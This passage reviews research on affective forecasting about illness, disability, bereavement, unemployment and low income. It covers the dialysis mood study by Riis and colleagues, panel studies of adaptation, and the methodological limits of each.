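Measuring a forecasting error requires a prediction and a report on the same scale. Riis and colleagues collected both. They matched 49 dialysis patients with 49 healthy people of the same sex and race and of similar age and education. The average age was 49, and the patients had been on dialysis for an average of 3.3 years. Everyone carried a handheld computer for seven days. It beeped at a random moment in every 90-minute stretch of the day (two-hour stretch for the first few pairs), and they tapped a button to rate their mood just before the beep, from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). Patients answered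 39 times on average and healthy people 43 times.

In interviews before and after the week, participants estimated what percentage of a typical week, and of the week just past, they spent at each of the five mood levels. Someone who guesses 50% slightly pleasant, 30% neutral and 20% slightly unpleasant gets a score of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, which can be compared directly with the average of the moods reported at the beeps. Then everyone read a description of life on dialysis and estimated what their moods would be if they lived that way. The patients also estimated what their moods would be if they had never had kidney disease.

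| Average mood (−2 to 2) | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Typical week, estimated beforehand | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| The same week, recalled afterwards | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Typical week, estimated afterwards | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Life on dialysis, from the description | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Life without kidney disease | 1.16 | |

The recorded moods of the two groups differed by 0.13, which could be due to chance (p = .16). Each group, however, misjudged the other's condition:

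Healthy people's error about dialysis: −0.38 − 0.70 = −1.08

Patients' error about health: 1.16 − 0.83 = +0.33

Healthy people who imagined being ill expected to be in an unpleasant mood on average, but the patients' average mood was pleasant. The healthy people's forecasts were off by more than one step on a five-step scale and, unusually for a forecasting error, had the wrong sign.

Patients also overestimated how much kidney disease affects mood, though by less than healthy people did. They thought they would have been 0.55 points happier in a typical week if they had never been ill, while healthy people thought dialysis would make them 1.05 points less happy. Riis and colleagues suggest that patients may have imagined the joy of suddenly being well and assumed it would last. Alternatively, these patients might really have been happier than their healthy matches without the disease. A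 comparison between different people can't rule that out, but it would be a coincidence if illness had brought an unusually cheerful group down to almost exactly the normal level.

The dialysis patients described their moods accurately, but they seem to have been wrong about how much better they would feel without the disease. In a sense, they were outsiders to that life. Their error bears on the third premise of the vindication argument, that insiders make no errors of comparable size about their own condition. A patient deciding whether to risk a transplant operation needs to know both how they feel now and how much better they would feel without the disease.

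Levine and colleagues found that people misread general questions, but this is a smaller problem here because participants had to say what percentage of a typical week they would spend in each of five moods. Most of the healthy people were also told to imagine that they had been on dialysis for at least a year, so they had no reason to describe the first few weeks. The description was not too bleak either, since patients who used it to estimate their moods arrived at 0.63, almost the same as their estimate for their own typical week.

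### Do patients exaggerate how well they feel?

If patients' summaries of their week were too cheerful, the moods they recorded during the week should be lower than those summaries suggest. At each beep, a patient only has to notice how she feels. To pretend to be happier than she was, she would have to misreport her mood about forty times, mostly with nobody watching.

The patients' summaries of their moods matched their records. Before the week, they estimated their typical mood at 0.78. This was 0.08 above what they recorded, a difference well within what chance could produce. Afterwards, they recalled the week's average exactly. The healthy people, however, underestimated their moods by 0.16 beforehand and by 0.23 when recalling them afterwards.

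As a result, a researcher who had asked only for summaries would have found the patients slightly happier than the healthy people (0.78 against 0.67), although the patients' recorded moods were slightly lower. Riis and colleagues suggest that healthy people's underestimates of their own moods could account for some of the gap between outsiders' predictions and insiders' reports. They could not account for much of it, because even if the whole 0.23 underestimate carried over into the healthy people's forecasts about dialysis, it would explain only about a fifth of their error of 1.08.

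Momentary reports depend little on memory, but scale recalibration could still affect them. Riis and colleagues can't rule it out, though they doubt that it happened. Loewenstein, Smith and colleagues later tested for it in people with lung disease or diabetes and reported ruling it out.

The ratings of pain and tiredness make the question harder to dismiss. At each beep, participants also rated both from 0 to 6. Patients and healthy people both averaged 2.1 for tiredness and did not differ reliably in pain (1.4 and 1.1). Yet when the first thirty pairs rated their general health from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor), the patients averaged 3.8 and the healthy people 2.2. It is surprising that people with failed kidneys reported no more tiredness than healthy people. Perhaps they had stopped counting a certain level of fatigue as tiredness, or perhaps the patients who took part were in better shape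 than most patients.

### Who took part, and how small a difference they could reveal

The nine dialysis centres, all near Ann Arbor in Michigan, had 299 patients. The researchers excluded 45 who were blind, deaf or illiterate, had dementia, or did not speak English. Ninety of the other 254 agreed to take part. Of these, 82 finished, 69 answered enough of the beeps, and 49 could be paired with a healthy volunteer. The final sample was about a sixth of the patients at the centres.

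If the patients who declined to take part were less happy than the volunteers, the average of 0.70 would be too high. Riis and colleagues checked this by giving a one-question survey to most of those who had declined. The 99 who answered rated their average mood in a typical week at 0.74 on the same scale. Patients who dropped out and patients without a match had recorded moods of about 0.69. These are good reasons to think the volunteers were not unusually cheerful. But 65 of the 164 people who declined never answered the survey, partly because of an administrative mistake and partly because many said they were too tired.

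The survey gives no information about patients who were never approached. Diabetes is a common cause of both kidney failure and blindness, so excluding blind patients probably removed some of the sickest. Patients in hospital would have been hard to recruit at a dialysis centre. People who find dialysis unbearable and stop usually die within weeks, so a study at dialysis centres can't include the patients for whom outsiders' forecasts were most accurate.

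The sample was also too small to establish that the two groups were equally happy. The researchers calculated that it would miss a difference of 0.23 one time in five. They call any difference that might remain small, but 0.23 on this scale is equivalent to moving 23% of a person's waking hours down a step, for example from slightly pleasant to neutral. That is about 26 hours a week, which most people would care about. Even the observed difference of 0.13 corresponds to about 15 hours.

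From the reported statistics, the true difference in mood probably lies between a tiny advantage for the patients and an advantage of about 0.3 for healthy people. At 0.3, adaptation to dialysis would be far from complete, but healthy people, who predicted a difference of 1.05, would still have overestimated it more than threefold. The study therefore provides strong evidence that outsiders are too pessimistic about dialysis, but much weaker evidence that dialysis does no harm to mood.

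### Emergency staff and physicians

The healthy participants were recruited through a newspaper advertisement and may have known nothing about dialysis. Doctors and nurses might be expected to predict better, because they know a good deal about the conditions they treat.

Gerhart, Koziol-McLain and colleagues (1994), in *Quality of life following spinal cord injury*, surveyed emergency nurses, technicians and doctors at trauma centres. Only 18% thought they would be glad to be alive with a severe spinal cord injury, while 92% of a comparison group with such injuries said they were glad to be alive. Of the staff, 17% expected that their quality of life would be average or better if they were injured, while 86% of the injured people said that theirs was.

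Differences in wording or mood cannot easily explain gaps this large. Still, the injured people had survived the first dangerous period and were well enough to answer questions, and some who were not glad to be alive may have died or declined to take part. A person can also be glad to be alive and still feel that the injury has made her life much worse.

Emergency staff meet patients in the first hours after an accident, when they are in pain and terrified, and seldom see them again. A nurse who has treated fifty people with broken necks may therefore never have seen any of them on an ordinary day. Her experience could make her more confident in her forecast of life after such an injury without making it more accurate. This matters because emergency staff may have to decide quickly how hard to try to keep someone alive.

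*Physicians' Perceptions of People with Disability and Their Health Care* (Iezzoni, Rao and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 714 practising US physicians. Of these, 82.4% said people with significant disability have a worse quality of life than non-disabled people. Only 40.7% were very confident they could provide the same quality of care to patients with a disability.

The 82.4% figure doesn't by itself show that physicians are mistaken, though it is often cited as evidence of prejudice or ignorance. The accident victims in Brickman and colleagues' study were less happy than the comparison group, and the people Schulz and Decker questioned were slightly below the average for their age. Both results are consistent with the belief that people with significant disabilities are on average a little worse off. Showing an error would require knowing how much worse physicians think these lives are. The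 emergency staff's answers are better evidence because people with the condition answered the same questions.

### Exercises that widen attention

The dialysis study shows that healthy people's forecasts are badly wrong but does not explain why. The cause could be the focusing illusion, a failure to foresee adaptation, or both. Researchers have tried to separate these explanations by giving people an exercise that should correct one of these errors and checking whether their judgments change.

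Wilson and colleagues' football diary is the model for exercises meant to broaden people's focus. Ubel, Loewenstein and colleagues (2001) used a similar exercise in *Do Nonpatients Underestimate the Quality of Life Associated with Chronic Health Conditions*. Members of the public imagined having paraplegia, a below-the-knee amputation or partial blindness, and considered how the condition would affect many different areas of their lives before rating their quality of life. If they had been focusing too narrowly, this should have raised their ratings.

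In three experiments with ten versions of the questionnaire, ratings rose significantly only once, and by a small amount. The versions differed in many ways, including the condition, the areas of life, how people answered, and whether they first rated their own current quality of life. One significant rise in ten is close to what chance would produce. If each version were a separate two-sided test at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one significant rise would be about 22% (1 − 0.975¹⁰) even if the exercise never worked.

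In three web experiments reported in *Effect of Assessment Method on the Discrepancy between Judgments of Health Disorders*, Baron, Asch and colleagues (2003) asked people to rate the severity of common disorders such as acne and arthritis. People who had a disorder tended to rate it as less severe than people who did not. If anything, this gap grew when everyone rated several attributes one by one and the researchers combined the ratings into a weighted average. The gap should have shrunk if people without arthritis, for example, had been thinking only about whatever arthritis affects most.

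That result also counts against the focusing illusion, but in these experiments, as in many comparisons of this kind, patients and healthy people may be judging different cases. Someone with arthritis may rate her own mild case, while someone without it imagines a severe one, and both could be right about the case they have in mind. Riis and colleagues avoided this problem by having both groups respond to the same description.

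Baron and colleagues found that people thought a disorder would affect them less than it would affect others. Comparing self-ratings with judgments of others can therefore inflate the gap between them. This may have happened in the California study, but not in the dialysis study, where the healthy people predicted their own moods.

The focusing illusion may still play a part in judgments of illness. Asking people to consider what paraplegia would do to their work, friendships and hobbies may not have widened their attention at all, because they were still thinking about paraplegia and may have come up with problems that hadn't occurred to them. The football diary, by contrast, asked fans about their classes and meals without mentioning the game. Walsh mentions that forecasts did become more moderate when Ayton, Pott and Elwakili (2007) had people consider a day in the life of someone with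 HIV.

Ubel, Jepson and Loewenstein (2005), in *Disability and Sunshine*, tried several other ways to widen attention. Three of them appear in an adapted form in Hikmiah and Rahajeng (2020), in *Sawang-sinawang*, a later experiment with Indonesian students who imagined that a sudden accident had left them permanently disabled:

- Students in the "concrete events" group rated how much better or worse eight ordinary activities would be, among them visiting friends, paying bills, getting stuck in traffic and arguing with family.
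- Students in the "time-weighted" group wrote down the five activities that had taken up most of their time the day before, and then rated how disability would change each one.
- Students in the "better or worse" group listed three aspects of life that would get worse, three that would stay the same and three that would get better.

The first two exercises are better designed than a list of life's main areas. The first includes events that paralysis doesn't make much worse, such as a tax bill. The second starts from what a person did yesterday, so she can't dwell only on activities like skiing. Even so, none of the exercises that widened attention reliably raised ratings in *Disability and Sunshine*.

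In the Indonesian study, students rated life with a disability on a scale from 0 (as bad as death) to 100 (perfect health). The average rating was 49.9 after the "better or worse" exercise, 45.0 after concrete events and 39.6 after the time-weighted exercise. Only the difference between the highest and the lowest was statistically reliable. Hikmiah and Rahajeng conclude that the exercises reduced the focusing illusion, but every student did one of them. Without a group that did none, it is impossible to tell whether the "better or worse" exercise raised ratings, the time-weighted exercise lowered them, or both. The "better or worse" exercise also required students to think of three ways in which disability would improve their lives, which strongly hinted that they should give higher ratings.

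Having people judge from a more distant point of view is another possible way to reduce the influence of a vivid detail, but it made very little difference in *Subjective well-being and valuation of future health states* (Walasek, Brown and Ovens, 2019). About 600 people recruited online judged how various levels of pain, disability, mental illness and other problems would change life satisfaction. Some answered for themselves now, some for themselves in their late sixties, and some for an average person.

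The researchers compared these forecasts with estimates that Dolan, Lee and Peasgood (2012) made from a large British household survey, in which people reported their health and life satisfaction. For the worst problem in that survey, a severe level of mental illness, the predicted loss was nearly five times the measured one (coefficients of −.707 and −.145). Most of the other predicted losses were also several times too large.

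Part of that difference comes from how the numbers were calculated. The British analysis estimated the effect of each health problem while holding the others constant. Someone asked to imagine severe depression may also imagine losing her energy and her friends, which the analysis counted separately. So the true exaggeration is probably smaller than fivefold.

The forecasters were right that the worst mental illness would reduce their satisfaction more than the worst pain or physical limitation, but they seem to have overestimated its effect, along with the effects of the other health problems. This is evidence against the Happier Lives Institute's view that people underestimate how bad mental illness is, unless ratings of life satisfaction miss much of what is bad about it.

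### Exercises about adaptation

In *Disability and Sunshine*, the exercise that did affect people's judgments was predicting how their experience of a disability would change over the months. People who did this first gave less extreme ratings of life with the disability. Ubel and his co-authors concluded that failing to foresee adaptation explains more of outsiders' pessimism than the focusing illusion does.

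Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and Ubel (2005) got a similar result with a different kind of question, in an experiment that Walsh also describes. They used a person trade-off, which asks how many people in one state of health would have to be saved to match the value of saving a given number in another. Half the participants first considered how well they adapt to bad events in general and how they might adapt to paraplegia. They then placed a higher value on saving people with paraplegia, relative to saving healthy people, than participants who had not done this exercise. This was true both when the people to be saved were already paraplegic (p = .03) and when they would become so (p = .05).

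The exercise also brought the values for existing and new paraplegia to within 2% of each other. That makes sense if the exercise worked by getting people to think about adaptation. In a few years, someone newly paralysed will also have had years to adapt, so a person who looks that far ahead has little reason to value the lives of the two groups differently.

These experiments are the best evidence on what causes the gap, but participants asked to think about how well people cope can infer that the experimenter expects an optimistic answer. They might then raise their ratings even if they had already taken adaptation into account. The exercises that widened attention also gave hints about the expected answer but mostly failed to raise ratings, so a wish to please the experimenter is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A better test would include a condition to which people don't adapt.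 If the exercise raised forecasts for that condition just as much, it would be making people more optimistic without making them more accurate.

Focusing and adaptation also overlap. People adapt partly by ceasing to notice their changed circumstances, and Schkade and Kahneman explained the focusing illusion partly by outsiders' failure to realise this. According to Hikmiah and Rahajeng, Ubel and his co-authors counted the neglect of adaptation as a type of focusing illusion, in which people attend too much to the immediate impact of a change. The exercises are evidence against a narrower idea, that outsiders have simply forgotten the parts of life that a disability leaves alone. People can be reminded of those parts and remain just as pessimistic, perhaps because they assume that misery would spoil those parts too.

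The exercises also do not show how people adapt. Someone prompted to think about the future may realise that she would find new hobbies, stop noticing the wheelchair, or come to see her old ambitions as less important. Only the last is clearly the kind of reinterpretation that immune neglect concerns. The findings on rejected job applicants are still better evidence of immune neglect.

People can also expect too much adaptation. In two studies by Peeters, Smith and colleagues, people with new disabilities expected their well-being to improve significantly but later reported little improvement. If healthy people overlook adaptation and newly disabled people overestimate it, a reminder that most people cope would help healthy people but mislead newly disabled people.

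Baron and colleagues found that the gap between the judgments of people with and without a disorder varied in direction as well as size. Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005), in *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy*, suspected that outsiders would underestimate how bad conditions with no visible sign are, and found that people with chronic pain rated life with it as worse than people without it did. An outsider can picture a wheelchair or a dialysis machine, and may give it too much weight, but cannot picture constant pain in the same way. Telling healthy people that they would get used to such a condition would make them underestimate it further.

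## Studies that follow people through disability, bereavement and job loss

Panel surveys interview the same people every year about their work, health, families and satisfaction with life. Some of these people become disabled or lose a job or a spouse, and researchers can compare their answers from before and after the event. The dialysis study had no earlier answers to compare. *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill* (Diener, Lucas and Scollon, 2006) points out that studies without such answers reveal more about outsiders' forecasting errors than about adaptation.

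The earlier answers matter because misfortune doesn't strike at random. In *Does Happiness Adapt?*, Oswald and Powdthavee (2007) followed 61 members of a British panel who became too disabled to work and were still disabled two years later. On a scale from 1 to 7, their life satisfaction averaged about 4.8 in the two years before, 3.7 in the year they became disabled and 4.1 two years after that. People without disabilities averaged 5.28. Comparing the two groups only at the end would have made it look as if disability had lowered satisfaction by about 1.2 points. It had fallen by only about 0.7, because the group was already about half a point less satisfied than people without disabilities.

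Studies can also measure their baseline too late. According to The Incidental Economist, satisfaction in these panels began to fall as much as two years before people became disabled, probably because many were already getting ill or living in difficult circumstances. A researcher who used the final year before disability as the baseline would underestimate the loss and overestimate the recovery.

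Researchers can also use panels to check who stays in the sample. If the unhappiest people die or stop answering, average life satisfaction among the rest will rise even if nobody has adapted. Oswald and Powdthavee found that neither becoming disabled nor having low life satisfaction reliably made people more likely to drop out the following year.

### How much satisfaction people regain after disability

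The best-known evidence against full adaptation comes from Lucas (2007), who used large panels in Germany and Britain. He followed 679 Germans for an average of about seven years before and seven years after they became disabled, and 272 Britons for about three and a half years before and five after. Their life satisfaction or happiness fell by 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations, depending on the group, and recovered little. In an earlier report of this work, which Diener and colleagues cite, people whom the authorities had certified as 100% disabled ended up 1.20 standard deviations below their own baseline, or roughly two points on the German panel's 0-to-10 scale.

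Oswald and Powdthavee used the same two surveys and found considerably more recovery. In the British data, they counted people as disabled only if they were too sick or disabled to work. They called a disability severe if it prevented at least one of four activities (housework, climbing stairs, dressing, or walking for ten minutes) and moderate if the person could do all four.

Their method was to estimate how much a current disability lowers life satisfaction, and then how much that effect shrinks if the person was also disabled in the previous three years. For severe disability, the figures on the seven-point scale were:

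Newly disabled: −0.600

Disabled for the previous three years as well: −0.600 − 0.055 + 0.249 ≈ −0.41

The estimated after-effect of past disability is −0.055, and experience reduces the effect of present disability by 0.249. Their sum offsets about a third of the original loss.

| | New disability | After three years | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate, all participants | −0.41 | −0.20 | About half |
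| Severe, all participants | −0.60 | −0.41 | About a third |
| Moderate, people interviewed every year | −0.35 | −0.04 | About nine-tenths |
| Severe, people interviewed every year | −0.64 | −0.23 | Almost two-thirds |

In the first two results, people regained about 50% and 30% of the happiness they had lost. The Incidental Economist wrongly describes this as a return to about 50% and 30% of their previous happiness, which would be a much worse outcome.

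The figures for moderate disability are uncertain because the softening effect of experience was not quite statistically significant in that group. The larger recovery among people who answered every year could mean that those who adapt well are more likely to stay in the survey. But when Oswald and Powdthavee limited the German data to people who answered every year, the estimated recovery became smaller, so there is no consistent sign of such a pattern.

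Oswald and Powdthavee suspect that their disagreement with Lucas comes from statistical method. Random-effects models, which are common, rely partly on comparisons between different people. If people with long-standing disabilities were less satisfied than average before they became disabled, such a model can make it look as though they never recovered. A fixed-effects model compares each person only with themselves at other times. When Oswald and Powdthavee used random effects, the loss of satisfaction from severe disability was 0.96 points at first and 1.06 after three years, which showed no adaptation. They did find adaptation when they used fixed effects. They describe Lucas's method as closer to random effects.

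This can't be the whole explanation. Oswald and Powdthavee tried a model similar to Lucas's on 248 Germans and still found adaptation, and they say they could not resolve all the differences. Replication Index's *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB* (2026), a review of research on life events, suggests another reason. Many of the people in Lucas's study were old, and their disability may have been one stage of a decline that ended in death. It would be surprising if their satisfaction had recovered, and their answers are weak evidence of how a thirty-year-old would adapt to losing a leg.

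Disability caused by an accident is a better test of adaptation, because it usually happens without a long illness beforehand. Only ten people in the British panel had been disabled by an accident for at least two years. Their satisfaction fell by nearly two points and then recovered slightly more than half of that loss, but with so few people the recovery could easily be due to chance.

In both analyses, severely disabled people remain less satisfied, on average, than they were before their disability. The constant c in the adaptation model represents this lasting change, and it seems to be clearly below zero for severe disability.

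### Forecasts made in the first year

Between 1991 and 2004, the German panel asked people how satisfied they were with their lives and then how they thought they would feel in five years, both on a scale from 0 to 10. Odermatt and Stutzer (2019), in *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events*, used these answers to test forecasts made after six kinds of event. They compared the forecast from the first interview after the event with the satisfaction people reported five years later.

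This design avoids much of the dispute over how people interpret forecasting questions, because the survey asked about life in general and did not mention the event. The forecasters had also lived with the change for up to a year. A woman whose husband died in March has experienced the first months of widowhood but is still an outsider to its sixth year.

Odermatt and Stutzer first estimated how far an event moved each person's forecast from her usual forecasts, and how far it moved her actual satisfaction from its usual level. "Usual" means more than three years before the event. They then subtracted one from the other:

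error = change in the forecast just after the event − change in satisfaction five years later

For widowhood this is −0.617 − 0.017 = −0.634, so the widowed were too pessimistic by about 0.63 points. The table gives rounded figures for all six events.

| | Satisfaction in the first year | Forecast for five years later | Satisfaction five years later | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widowhood | −1.24 | −0.62 | +0.02 | −0.63 |
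| Unemployment | −0.82 | −0.38 | −0.16 | −0.21 |
| Disability | −0.65 | −0.49 | −0.29 | −0.20 |
| Marriage | +0.35 | +0.20 | +0.07 | +0.13 |
| Separation | −0.60 | +0.05 | 0.00 | +0.05 |
| Divorce | −0.27 | +0.10 | −0.04 | +0.14 |

Widowed people expected to recover, but they underestimated their recovery by about half. Newly unemployed people underestimated theirs by about a third, and newly disabled people by 56%. Newlyweds overestimated how much of their extra happiness would last. The errors for separated and divorced people could easily be due to chance.

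Just after their loss, widowed people predicted an average satisfaction of 5.80 in five years' time, but the actual average was 6.84, more than a point higher. Many of them were old, though, and older Germans tend to be too gloomy about their future satisfaction even when they haven't been bereaved. After subtracting people's usual errors, Odermatt and Stutzer could link 0.63 points of the error to the bereavement.

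Of the three misfortunes, disability has the weakest result. It falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, and it depends on the year of the comparison. In the fourth year after becoming disabled, people were 0.50 points below their usual level, almost exactly what they had forecast for later on. The loss shrank to 0.29 points only in the sixth year, and it was 0.37 among people who had been disabled for longer.

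### Unforeseen adaptation or unforeseen luck

A widower may be happier than he expected because he got used to living alone, or because he met someone. To separate these explanations, Odermatt and Stutzer looked at people whose situation had not changed five years later. Those who were still widowed had been too pessimistic by 0.63 points, the same as the whole group. Those whose disability had not improved had been too pessimistic by 0.32. A new partner or a medical recovery can't explain these errors, so much of the error probably arose because people didn't foresee that they would adapt.

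Unemployment was different. People who were still out of work after five years had, if anything, been too optimistic, though there were too few of them to be sure. Their satisfaction showed no sign of adaptation. Newly unemployed people in general therefore seem to have been too pessimistic about their chances of leaving unemployment, or about how much better they would feel once they did.

Gloomy people may also be more likely to lose their jobs. Odermatt and Stutzer tested this with 358 people who became unemployed because their workplace closed, which has little to do with anyone's outlook. Their forecasts were too low by 0.49 points, more than twice the error among the unemployed as a whole.

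Scale recalibration is a smaller threat here than in comparisons between patients and healthy people, because people gave both the forecast and the later report after the event, so it would matter only if they changed how they used the scale over the next five years. The survey sometimes also asked people how satisfied they had been a year earlier, and for widowhood and unemployment these recalled ratings did not differ reliably from the ones given at the time. Odermatt and Stutzer couldn't run a clear test for disability. When they kept only people who had given both a forecast and a later report, the errors for all three events stayed roughly the same size, so dropouts are unlikely to have produced them.

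The order of the questions is a more serious worry. The question about the future always came straight after the one about the present, and a person who has just answered 4 may give another low number without much thought. But newly separated people were also very dissatisfied, and they correctly predicted a full recovery. Odermatt and Stutzer also suggest that the newly widowed may be uncomfortable telling an interviewer that they expect to be happier in five years. The separated have no such reason to hold back, so this might help explain why the widowed were more pessimistic, but it does not explain the pessimism of people whose factory has closed.

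### Too much hope after an operation

The German results suggest that people still share outsiders' pessimism after a few months with a condition. Patients who have just left hospital can instead be too optimistic. In *After Adversity Strikes*, Peeters, Smith and colleagues (2011) surveyed people about six weeks after a limb amputation and again about three months later. At the first survey, patients also predicted their answers to the second. The analysis covered 37 people, and the well-being score combined life satisfaction with how often they felt calm, energetic or depressed.

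| | First survey | Prediction for three months later | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-being | 56.2 | 63.4 | 56.1 |
| Physical functioning | 53.0 | 65.5 | 54.2 |
| General health | 41.4 | 50.0 | 35.0 |

Patients expected to improve in all three respects but did not reliably improve in any. In a second study, people with new colostomies expected their well-being to rise by about ten points in the month after their first survey, but it rose by about four. They made similar errors when predicting the following six months.

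Peeters and colleagues suggest that patients may have improved quickly in the weeks before the first survey and expected the improvement to continue. Amputees often have diabetes or vascular disease too, and while watching the wound heal they may have overlooked the chance that something else would go wrong. Four patients left the analysis because they needed further amputations. Patients may also have recalibrated the rating scale. Someone just out of hospital may call her health good compared with the week of the operation, then call the same health poor three months later.

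These patients expected too much and the disabled Germans expected too little, but both results may be right, because the patients were predicting the next few months and the Germans were predicting five years ahead. After the first year, satisfaction among disabled Germans hardly rose until the fifth. Someone on that path who expected to feel much better within a few months, and only a little better than that in five years, would be too hopeful about the first few months and too gloomy about the fifth year.

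The two studies also calculated the error differently. Odermatt and Stutzer removed each person's ordinary optimism or pessimism, whereas Peeters and colleagues had no measurements from before the operation and no comparison group. If most people expect next month to be better than this one, some of the error they found was unrelated to losing a limb. The samples were also small, so the size of the error is uncertain.

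Healthy outsiders who imagine a colostomy compare it with normal bowel function, so they think mainly about what they would lose. New patients have already lost that function and compare next month with this one. Peeters and colleagues think this difference may explain why the two groups' errors run in opposite directions. Patients who have to decide within months whether to press for another operation may rely on wrong forecasts, even though they know the condition from experience.

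### Ostomies that surgeons can reverse

*Happily Hopeless* (Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2009) compared 41 patients with reversible ostomies, who could hope for surgery to restore normal bowel function, with 30 patients whose ostomies were permanent. The ostomies were either colostomies, which open the large intestine, or ileostomies, which open the small intestine. Whether an ostomy is reversible depends mostly on the patient's anatomy, so the two groups had roughly the same disability but different prospects.

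| | One week after leaving hospital | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction (1 to 7), reversible | 4.44 | 3.95 |
| Life satisfaction (1 to 7), permanent | 4.06 | 4.52 |
| Quality of life (0 to 10), reversible | 5.80 | 5.29 |
| Quality of life (0 to 10), permanent | 5.57 | 6.89 |

Patients with permanent ostomies became more satisfied, but those who could expect a reversal did not. The two groups reported similar trouble with symptoms such as leaking bags. Smith and colleagues suggest that people may put off the effort and pain of coming to terms with a loss while there is a chance they won't have to. Hoping for a better future may also keep reminding them of what is wrong with the present.

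By the six-month survey, however, 13 patients in the reversible group had had their reversal, and the researchers left out their later answers. The rest were still waiting, and some may have been unhappy because of a delay or a complication. Only 14 patients with reversible ostomies and 19 with permanent ones gave usable answers at both the start and the end, though the pattern among them was the same. Cancer was also much more common in the permanent group (18 of 30 patients, against 7 of 41), and some patients with cancer may have become happier as it grew clearer that they would live. Smith and colleagues adjusted for the cause of the ostomy, but the sample was too small to settle whether cancer explained the difference between the groups.

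The study also appears to use the same 107 Michigan patients as the colostomy study by Peeters and colleagues, so the two are not independent evidence. Peeters and colleagues found no sign that patients with permanent and reversible colostomies differed in the size of their forecasting errors.

In interviews for *Experiences and coping with the altered body image in digestive stoma patients*, some patients said they coped better with a temporary ostomy because they knew it would end, and one thought a permanent one would leave them "definitely" more down. That last remark is an affective forecast by someone without a permanent ostomy. Another patient, who had chosen not to risk a reversal, said the ostomy had become part of them. According to *Strategies for learning to live again* (Whiteley, Stanaway and Randall, 2026), researchers still know little about how adaptation to temporary and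 permanent ostomies differs.

If the result holds up, it complicates any attempt to rank conditions by how satisfied the people who have them are. Almost everybody would rather have a reversible disability than a permanent one, and Smith and colleagues don't suggest that surgeons should make ostomies permanent when they could make them reversible.

### Conditions people adapt to least

Of the events in the German table, widowhood causes the deepest fall in satisfaction and the fullest recovery, but estimates of how long recovery takes vary a good deal. Odermatt and Stutzer found satisfaction close to its earlier level by the fourth year. The Association for Psychological Science's *New Study Reports on the State of Human Happiness*, which summarises a review by Lucas, gives about seven years. Diener and colleagues put it at about eight, with recovery still not quite complete. The difference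 may be partly because Odermatt and Stutzer included people who found new partners and adjusted their estimates for age.

Lucas's work also suggested that people do not fully recover from divorce, whereas Odermatt and Stutzer found that their satisfaction returned close to its usual level within about five years. Replication Index offers a way to reconcile these results, using German data on whether people had a partner in 2008, 2012 and 2016. People with a partner throughout averaged 7.27 out of 10. Those who no longer had one by 2016 averaged 6.36, and those who had been without one since 2012 averaged 6.71, the same as people who had been single all along. On this evidence, losing a partner lowers satisfaction most at first, and being without one continues to lower it. But these comparisons are between different people, and less satisfied people may find it harder to keep or find a partner.

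Unemployment is the clearest example of a condition people don't adapt to. Replication Index concludes that satisfaction stays low while people are out of work and rises when they find a job. Earlier studies found that satisfaction remained lower even after re-employment, but later studies with better controls did not. Much of the harm seems to come from lost income, which another year without work doesn't restore.

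Poole (2022) found in a later British panel that severity matters most for disability. Severe but short-term disabilities lowered life satisfaction by about half a point out of 7 in the first year. Using the same survey, Stockel (2023), in *Adaptation in life satisfaction and self-assessed health to disability*, followed 9,543 people with a new long-standing illness or disability. Their life satisfaction recovered more than their ratings of their own health did. They seem to have still considered themselves unwell but minded it less, which is evidence against the idea that they had simply lowered their standard for good health.

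Progressive illnesses should be among the hardest to adapt to, because the circumstances keep changing. Replication Index contrasts a young person who loses a leg and gets good rehabilitation with an older person whose multiple sclerosis is getting worse. It also cites Bogart (2014), in which people born with a mobility disability were more satisfied with their lives than people who had acquired one. Whether people were born with their disability mattered more than how long they had lived with it. If time alone brought adaptation, people who had acquired a disability decades earlier should have caught up. Perhaps people born with a disability were more satisfied because they never had to give up plans made before they had one.

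The panels are less informative about chronic pain and mental illness. The studies by Lucas and by Oswald and Powdthavee graded disability by how much it limited people and did not separate its causes, so their averages may combine people with spinal injuries and people with severe depression. Griffith University's *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life* identifies Australians with psychosocial and physical disabilities as needing more support, especially where the condition limits their work. It also reports that the "disability paradox", in which people with serious disabilities describe their quality of life as high, did not hold over time. But measures of health-related quality of life usually cover what people are physically able to do, so disabled people can score low on them while being content with their lives.

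People with similar conditions also adapt differently. Boyce and Wood, in *Personality prior to disability determines adaptation*, found that people who had been more agreeable before they became disabled regained lost life satisfaction faster and more completely. An average recovery of a third of the lost satisfaction might therefore include some people who recover entirely and others who hardly recover at all, so a newly disabled person can't predict her own recovery from the average.

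## Surveys of income and poverty

Surveys show that outsiders overestimate how unhappy poor people are, but people who become poor show little sign of getting used to poverty. People hardly adapt to unemployment either.

### Predicted and reported moods at low incomes

In *Would You Be Happier If You Were Richer?*, Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues (2006) asked working women in Texas what percentage of the previous day they had spent in a bad mood, which included feeling "a little low or irritable". The women also estimated how much time people in various circumstances typically spend in a bad mood.

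| Percentage of time in a bad mood | Reported | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Household income under $20,000 | 32.0 | 57.7 |
| Household income over $100,000 | 19.8 | 25.7 |
| Closely supervised at work | 36.5 | 64.3 |
| Not closely supervised | 19.1 | 22.3 |
| No health insurance | 26.6 | 49.7 |
| Excellent benefits | 22.2 | 19.2 |
| Woman over 40, alone | 21.4 | 41.1 |
| Woman over 40, married | 23.1 | 27.9 |

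The women expected people with low incomes to spend 32 percentage points more of their time in a bad mood than people with high incomes. The reported difference was 12 points. Over a 16-hour day, the predicted difference is about five hours and the reported difference is about two. The women also overestimated bad moods among high earners by 6 points, so some of their 26-point overestimate for low earners may come from a general belief that other people are gloomy.

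Kahneman and colleagues attribute the rest to the focusing illusion, which Schkade and Kahneman had found in judgments about California. The same pattern appeared for supervision, insurance and living alone, which fits that explanation. But the researchers didn't vary the women's attention, so the survey can't show that attention caused the error. It also included only 64 low earners, all of whom had jobs. People who are poor because they can't find work may have much worse days.

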